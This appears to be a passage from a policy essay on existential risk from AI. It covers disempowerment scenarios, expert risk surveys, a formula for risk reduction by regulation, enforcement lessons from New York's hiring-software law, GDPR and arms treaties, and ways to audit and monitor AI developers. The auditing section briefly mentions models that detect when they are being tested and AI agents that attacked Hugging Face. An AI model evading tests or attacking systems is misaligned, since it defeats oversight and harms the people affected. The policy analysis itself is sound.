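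If AI does the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that replaces them. Wages then shrink, and people have less power as customers and strikers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens who pay little tax. The companies can also use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder for citizens to change course by voting.

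Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. The harsher outcome is clearly a catastrophe, but the milder one is an existential catastrophe only if losing control over the future is terrible in itself, which someone who cares mainly about living standards might deny.

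It is hard to believe that people would let this happen. In the early stages they would still have votes, property and armies, and could tax AI and share the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same companies would be using their growing power to prevent such a tax. Oil states offer some support for this account, since several of them share their wealth while giving citizens little say, but Norway has both oil money and a strong democracy.

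*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another premise of such scenarios, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could cause a deep recession or a revolt, and either could cut the investment that pays for better AI. A slow disaster gives people time to respond, but it also makes it harder for them to agree that it has begun.

So far, the economic evidence is consistent with only the earliest stage of disempowerment. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Ordinary automation could produce the same pattern without leading to disempowerment.

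Safety rules for frontier models would hardly affect this route to harm, because every company could pass its audits and report every incident while replacing its staff with AI. The relevant laws would concern taxes, ownership, employment and political influence.

### What the experts estimate

Many researchers and executives have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade at greater than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives other estimates, including one of about 50%, without a time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Amodei's figure of one in four, which AP quotes, is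 for a future that goes "really, really badly", which could include outcomes far short of extinction.

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. In its general question, it asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%.

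AI Impacts released its fourth survey in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, and that the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

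The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. The panel answered a narrower question, about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, gives the experts' and superforecasters' median answers from late spring 2026.

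| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10% |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2030 | Median 0.3% |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | Median 5% |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2030 | Median 0.1% |
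| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | Median 2.4% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | "Dangerous capabilities" cause a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | 21.5% |

The last row looks far more alarming than the others mainly because it includes much smaller harms, such as a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody.

### Why nobody can check these numbers

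Estimates of the risk of human extinction are hard to check against outcomes. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 200 different days, we can count whether it rained on about 20 of them. Human extinction has never happened, and nobody would be around to record it. Surviving the century would be only weak evidence for a lower estimate. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk this century at 10% and an optimist puts it at 1%. If humanity survives, the pessimist will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the optimist 99%, so the evidence favours the optimist by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

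Disagreements about the steps in a chain of events also compound. Someone who gives each of the five steps to a loss of control a 50% chance, assuming the previous steps have happened, arrives at about 3% for the whole chain. Someone who gives each step 90% arrives at 59%. Either 50% or 90% might sound reasonable for any one step.

Each kind of estimate also has its own problems. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says many of them take the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it concealed the topic in its invitations, paid people to answer and sent many reminders. Those are sensible precautions against attracting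 only worried researchers, but they don't address the complaint about the questions, and they couldn't stop a sceptic like Dietterich from dropping out after reading the questions.

The researchers' other answers also depend heavily on wording. In the latest survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. Because their answers to two similar questions differ by 56 years, they may know a lot about building AI without being good at forecasting its effects.

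Superforecasters have the better forecasting record, but they earned it on questions that were answered within months or a few years. They often start from how frequently similar events have happened, which works well for elections but poorly for an event without precedent. Their views of AI are also changing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that within nine months both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact.

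People inside the companies may have seen models that outsiders haven't, which is a good reason to listen to them. But someone who thinks AI could kill everyone is more likely to take a job in AI safety, so a high estimate from a safety team partly reflects who joins it. Newspapers also have more reason to quote a researcher who says 50% than one who says 0.1%. Hinton called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

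In the study of 272 experts, participants saw one another's reasoning between rounds and could revise their answers. This can correct mistakes, but it can also lead people to adopt the same mistake.

Language models probably don't provide an independent estimate of this risk. Kauk put the AI Impacts survey question to 241 models, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among researchers. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, so a journalist who cites both the survey and a chatbot may be citing the same opinion twice.

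The surveys show that serious concern extends well beyond a few campaigners, but not whether the true risk is nearer 1% or 10%. A government shouldn't treat the difference between two medians as a measurement.

### How much of the risk comes from missing rules

Even a perfect estimate of the total risk wouldn't show how much of it rules could remove, because some dangerous systems would come from developers who obeyed every rule or whom no rule reached. Williams's 70% estimate assumes no regulation or slowdown. Without his estimate for a regulated world, readers can't calculate how much he thinks regulation would reduce the risk.

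Two of the surveys suggest that precautions and slower AI progress would help, though neither panel was asked what would happen if a particular law passed. The 272 experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if things continued as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, they put only five above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%, according to IDM. Forecasters on the other panel roughly doubled their estimates when told to assume rapid AI progress.

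A simple formula separates the two questions:

risk removed = baseline risk × share of developers covered × fraction by which compliance cuts their risk

Suppose the baseline risk is 5%, the rules cover 70% of developers, and compliance cuts those developers' risk by 30%. The rules then remove 5% × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 1 percentage point. The other 4 points remain, so in this example missing rules account for only about a fifth of the danger. All of these figures are illustrative, and changing one at a time gives very different results:

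| Change | Baseline risk | Share covered | Cut from compliance | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 70% | 30% | 1.05 points |
| Lower baseline | 0.5% | 70% | 30% | 0.1 points |
| Higher baseline | 20% | 70% | 30% | 4.2 points |
| Fewer developers | 5% | 30% | 30% | 0.45 points |
| All developers | 5% | 100% | 30% | 1.5 points |
| Weak rule | 5% | 70% | 5% | 0.2 points |
| Strong rule | 5% | 70% | 80% | 2.8 points |

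The rules remove less than 0.01 points when all three inputs are at their lowest values, and 16 points when all three are at their highest. Two people who agree that AI might cause extinction can therefore still disagree strongly about whether legislation is urgent.

The baseline should be the risk under existing laws. Otherwise, the formula will count the risk reduction from those laws as an effect of the new rules. The share of developers covered should also be weighted by the risk each one creates. If a law covers nine out of ten developers but the tenth creates half of the risk, the share covered is 50%, not 90%.

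The formula also assumes that rules don't change where people develop AI. Suppose that in the original example, developers responsible for 20 of the 70 percentage points of coverage move to a country without rules, where they take fewer precautions and become twice as dangerous. Those that stay contribute 1.75 points of risk, those that move contribute 2, and those the law never covered still contribute 1.5. The law has then raised the total risk from 5% to 5.25%. If the developers that moved were no more dangerous than before, the law would still have reduced the total by 0.75 points, to 4.25%.

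Rules can also reduce risk beyond the companies they cover. A test that one country requires, for example, might reveal a fault that developers everywhere then fix. The formula leaves out this benefit, the harm from delayed medicines, and the danger that a government misuses its new powers.

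## Whether enforceable rules would lower the risk

Nobody can observe how much a law reduces the risk of human extinction, so the last input in the risk-reduction formula has to come from experience with smaller dangers. New York City, for example, has had a binding AI rule since July 2023 but has hardly enforced it.

### New York's law on hiring software

Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain hiring and promotion software unless it has had a bias audit in the past year, as Mayuga (2025), the head of the city department that enforces the law, told the city council. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants that they use the software. An independent auditor must compare how often the software selects people of each sex and race. If the software selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio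 below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Employers who violate the law can be fined up to $1,500 a day.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each in autumn 2023, as a job applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The sample over-represented employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and the students couldn't see any notices that employers sent only to applicants.

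These low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use the same program and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said it didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, considers itself exempt, or doesn't use such software at all.

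Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, but a rejected applicant could use a low one as evidence in a discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But people in the auditing business told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

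Suppose publishing a bad audit brings a 10% chance of a lawsuit that costs $2 million, an expected cost of $200,000. Hiding the audit risks fines of at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If the city catches one offender in a hundred, the expected fine is about $5,500, so an employer that considers only money will hide the audit.

One in a hundred may be too high. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the law's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75%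 never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. But a shortage of complaints is poor evidence of compliance when most callers can't get through, and the 32 companies it checked had at least published something. The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. That change would have the most effect on an employer hiding an audit.

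Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using AI hiring tools because of Local Law 144, even though nobody was enforcing it. It is unknown whether applicants benefited, because human recruiters can also discriminate and don't have to publish their impact ratios.

New York shows how little a binding rule can achieve without detection, but not what the same rule would do if properly enforced. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested better enforcement of pollution limits. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported false readings. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to randomly assign auditors to some factories, pay those auditors from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. Their 2013 results showed that these auditors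 reported much more truthfully and that the factories they audited cut their pollution, although the legal limits hadn't changed. This is strong evidence that enforcement can reduce harm, at least when an inspector can measure it with an instrument.

### What a strict digital law can cost

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, has all five parts of an enforceable rule, including fines of up to 4% of a company's annual revenue. The working paper *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47.2%.

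The apps that left accounted for only about 3.3% of usage, so users lost little at first. They lost more from the apps that were never launched. Developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so fewer launches also mean fewer successes, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Janßen and colleagues use an economic model to estimate that the benefit to users, beyond anything they pay, would eventually be 32% lower than without the law.

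The study has no real control group. Within a year, 42.1% of apps made in the EU disappeared, compared with 37.7% to 50% of those made in six distant countries, including Japan and India. The researchers think the rates were similar because the law affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide change with another cause would produce the same pattern. They have other evidence for their explanation. Apps that asked for sensitive data were nearly twice as likely to disappear in the first quarter as apps that didn't, and in a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law.

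The GDPR was meant to cause some of those losses, and little is lost when an app that can survive only by misusing personal data disappears. The researchers didn't put a value on the gain in privacy, so we can't tell from the study whether the GDPR did more good than harm.

The finding applies well to small companies that build hiring tools or tutoring apps on someone else's model. Like app developers, they face high compliance costs, and nobody knows which of their products will succeed. The EU's coming duties for high-risk AI could therefore discourage many useful products. The finding applies much less well to the companies that train frontier models, because there are only a few of them, they already spend heavily on each model, and laws such as California's put the strictest duties on those with large revenues. But if a strict law led one of them to withhold a model from Europe, every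 small European company that had built a product on that model would also suffer.

### Germs, gases, refrigerants and aircraft

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the truth came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial secrets without catching cheats. States seem to have obeyed the blinding-laser protocol without inspectors, but they had much less to gain by breaking it.

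The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, set up an organisation that inspects chemical plants and checks the destruction of weapons. By July 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes in all. However, Syria joined in 2013 without declaring everything it had, and the organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Members may demand a short-notice inspection of any suspicious site, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

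The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that didn't join, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. A fund helped poorer countries switch, and manufacturers could sell substitutes. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals the protocol controls. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted.

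Civil aviation relies mainly on national licences and shared international standards. Governments approve each aircraft design and license pilots, and independent investigators publish the causes of accidents. Around 1970, airlines worldwide had roughly one passenger death per 350,000 boardings, compared with about one per 13 million in recent years. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of approval that isn't independent. The US regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft.

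AI has something in common with all four technologies:

| Regime | What AI has in common | How AI differs |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | The same equipment serves peaceful and harmful purposes | Training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, which is harder to hide than a germ laboratory |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors could visit a limited number of large sites | Inspectors can weigh a chemical, but a model is easy to copy and its abilities are hard to measure |
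| Montreal Protocol | A few producers and a narrow supply chain, in AI's case for advanced chips | No substitute offers the same benefits without the danger, and air samples reveal nothing |
| Civil aviation | Companies can test a product before release and record how it behaves in use | Models change every few months, and the worst accident might leave nobody to learn from it |

None of these histories isolates the effect of the rules. Aircraft also became safer because engines improved, and CFCs would have been much harder to ban without substitutes. The contrast between the two weapons treaties is more informative, since both ban weapons that most governments condemn. But chemical weapons are also less useful to modern armies than they were, so inspections don't fully explain the success of the chemical weapons treaty.

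The Montreal Protocol's trade rule would be the easiest part to copy. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so the countries where they operate could refuse to supply any data centre that didn't admit inspectors. Data centres could still use the chips they already had without admitting inspectors, until those chips wore out or became obsolete. A government that thought AI would decide its rivalry with another power might pay almost any price to get chips elsewhere, whereas few governments cared that much about refrigerants.

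### How outsiders could check AI developers

Inspectors would first need to know what to look for. An independent audit can show whether a company followed its own procedures and how a model behaved in particular tests. It can miss a model the company doesn't show the auditor, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses Local Law 144 to illustrate another weakness. The city largely left auditors to work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer and its auditor usually couldn't see inside the software because an outside vendor ran it.

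Auditors can already examine a cooperative developer's models, but they don't yet have an agreed standard like those for company accounts. Applying the lesson from Gujarat would be easier than agreeing on a standard. A law could have the regulator choose the auditor and collect the fee from the developer, so that the auditor wouldn't depend on the developer for work.

Incident reports can reveal failures that no inspector would have thought to test for. They miss whatever the company hides or fails to notice, such as the Medicare incident, which OpenAI apparently overlooked for weeks. This method is the furthest along in law, since the EU, California and New York have all legislated for it. However, Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that the EU's and California's rules provide no way to escalate a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible. Aviation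 offers a model for reporting near misses. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others, and the US regulator generally doesn't penalise people who promptly report an unintentional violation. Engineers at AI companies have no comparable system for reporting near misses.

Evaluators who work inside the company could see much more. The US nuclear regulator stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, where they can walk into the control room unannounced. An evaluator with similar access at OpenAI in July could have checked whether anyone was watching the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But evaluators may not know about a second project in another building. They may also grow too friendly with the people they supervise, which is why the nuclear regulator rotates its inspectors. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit evaluators,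 but no law yet requires developers to do so.

Tracking large computing clusters could reveal that second project. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity. The cluster then performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and passes California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. An inspector who knows the number of chips can therefore calculate the largest model a company could have trained there in a given time. To find out what the company used the chips for, the inspector also needs reliable records of the work they did.

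Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could keep some of those records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal for them to identify their customers, much as banks do, and help enforce the rules. The proposal would not cover developers that own their data centres. Inspecting individual requests to a model would intrude on users' privacy far more than recording that a customer rented 50,000 chips for three months.

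A more basic difficulty is that a model's abilities no longer depend only on how much computing went into its training. A developer can let a finished model run longer on each answer, or have it generate many answers and select the best. In Ansari's example, an ability that would normally require 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model used more computing per answer. The lower figure is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers can also stay below the threshold by adapting or reusing parts of existing models.

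Ansari looked at 20 ways to monitor or control models while people are using them. He judged that 15 rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses, but that none would be adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. A second person checked seven of his ratings and agreed exactly on five, so the ratings are partly a matter of judgement, but the general pattern is believable. Existing tools can help a regulator supervise a company that mostly cooperates, but they can't yet prove to one superpower that another is obeying a treaty.

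Combining detection methods helps most when they don't depend on the same evidence. Suppose an audit has a 30% chance of exposing a forbidden training run, while an employee's report and the chip records each have a 20% chance. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 55%. A fine of just under twice the company's gain would then deter the company. But if the auditor and the inspector of chip records both rely on logs that the company has falsified, only the employee's report can expose the run, and the fine would have to be five times the gain.

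### When one country's rules reach another's developers

The GDPR changed conduct well beyond Europe. Janßen and colleagues found that the apps that disappeared from Google's store in Germany had also left stores aimed at countries outside the EU, so many people lost apps because of a law that gave them no rights. In New York, by contrast, one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in the city but still used them in other places, so the law changed nothing for its applicants elsewhere.

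In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) writes that a frontier developer's compliance team can prepare documents for Europe alone or documents that regulators in other countries can also use. He argues that a developer can vary its paperwork by market while keeping the model the same. Schwab and colleagues summarise the difference with the GDPR, which required companies to rebuild their data systems and so left them no reason to maintain a weaker version for everyone else. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because the EU might eventually require changes to the model itself.

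Even that exception may be narrower than it sounds. Developers shape much of a model's behaviour in later stages of training, which usually cost far less than the first stage. A company could therefore make a more cautious version for Europe from the same base model. It would do this only if customers elsewhere valued the less cautious version enough to cover the cost of maintaining both.

Some duties can't be limited to Europe. A thief who copies a model from a server in California has the same model that Europeans use, so a duty to protect it from theft has to apply wherever the company keeps it. Similarly, a developer that must isolate and monitor its agents during tests can't do so only for European users. The EU's rules are therefore most likely to protect people elsewhere when they cover how a company guards and tests its models, provided the EU can enforce them.

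Whether enforceable rules can lower the risk is partly a political question. Schwab and colleagues set out the objections of Anton Leicht, who thinks that strict European enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that international agreements can't bind a US government determined to keep control of its AI industry. He adds that earlier European technology laws could spread abroad because few people were paying attention, whereas people are now paying attention to AI. His first objection is serious, since both companies the Commission is questioning about the summer's incidents are American. But the EU doesn't need the US government's permission to remove a product from its own market, though it would lose that leverage over a developer that chose to leave.

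### Proposals for a global pact

In November 2026 the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, officials hope that President Trump's losses in the midterm elections and voters' anger at technology companies will make a deal more likely. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss it with the new Congress but expects progress to take time. Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology policy, is raising the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She argues that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and will probably happen again.

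The elections help less than EU officials might hope, because Congress can pass laws and question officials, but the president negotiates with other countries. A formal treaty also needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, Europe probably has the best chance of getting the United States to join a modest agreement, such as one to share incident reports.

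Russell and others want the EU to support an international board for AI, Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the banking crisis. That board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, who agree on standards, apply them through their own laws and review one another's progress. It can't fine a bank or a country. A similar board for AI could fairly quickly work out a common way to test models and report incidents, because governments wouldn't need to ratify a treaty first. But it would leave enforcement to its members, so a country that didn't want to restrain its developers could do nothing.

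Canada might also lead a smaller group. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports on a meeting in Ottawa where policy experts wanted countries other than the superpowers to shape the rules together. Some feared in private that the United States wasn't acting in good faith on AI safety. These countries could agree to buy only models that had passed a shared test. The more of the world's customers they represented, the harder it would be for a developer to ignore them. But they couldn't inspect a laboratory in California or Shenzhen without an invitation, and a company doesn't need foreign customers for a model it uses only internally.

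In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues propose a treaty in two layers. Countries would first agree on general aims and a procedure, then add protocols with specific duties. The ozone treaties worked this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained little more than promises to cooperate and do research, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. Climate negotiators used the same method with much less success. They agreed on a framework in 1992 and binding targets for rich countries in 1997, but the United States never ratified those targets, and global emissions kept rising.

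Chatham House, a British think tank, doubts that effective global coordination is possible yet. According to Schwab and colleagues, it believes that too much information about what models can do is in private hands, that the great powers are unwilling to bind themselves, and that this will change only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. The Hugging Face attack was arguably a small crisis of that kind, but so far it has led only to investigations and proposals. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can meanwhile close the gaps in their own laws, for example by giving the bodies that test models the power to act on the results. An agreement would be easier to enforce if its members already had inspectors who knew how to examine a model.
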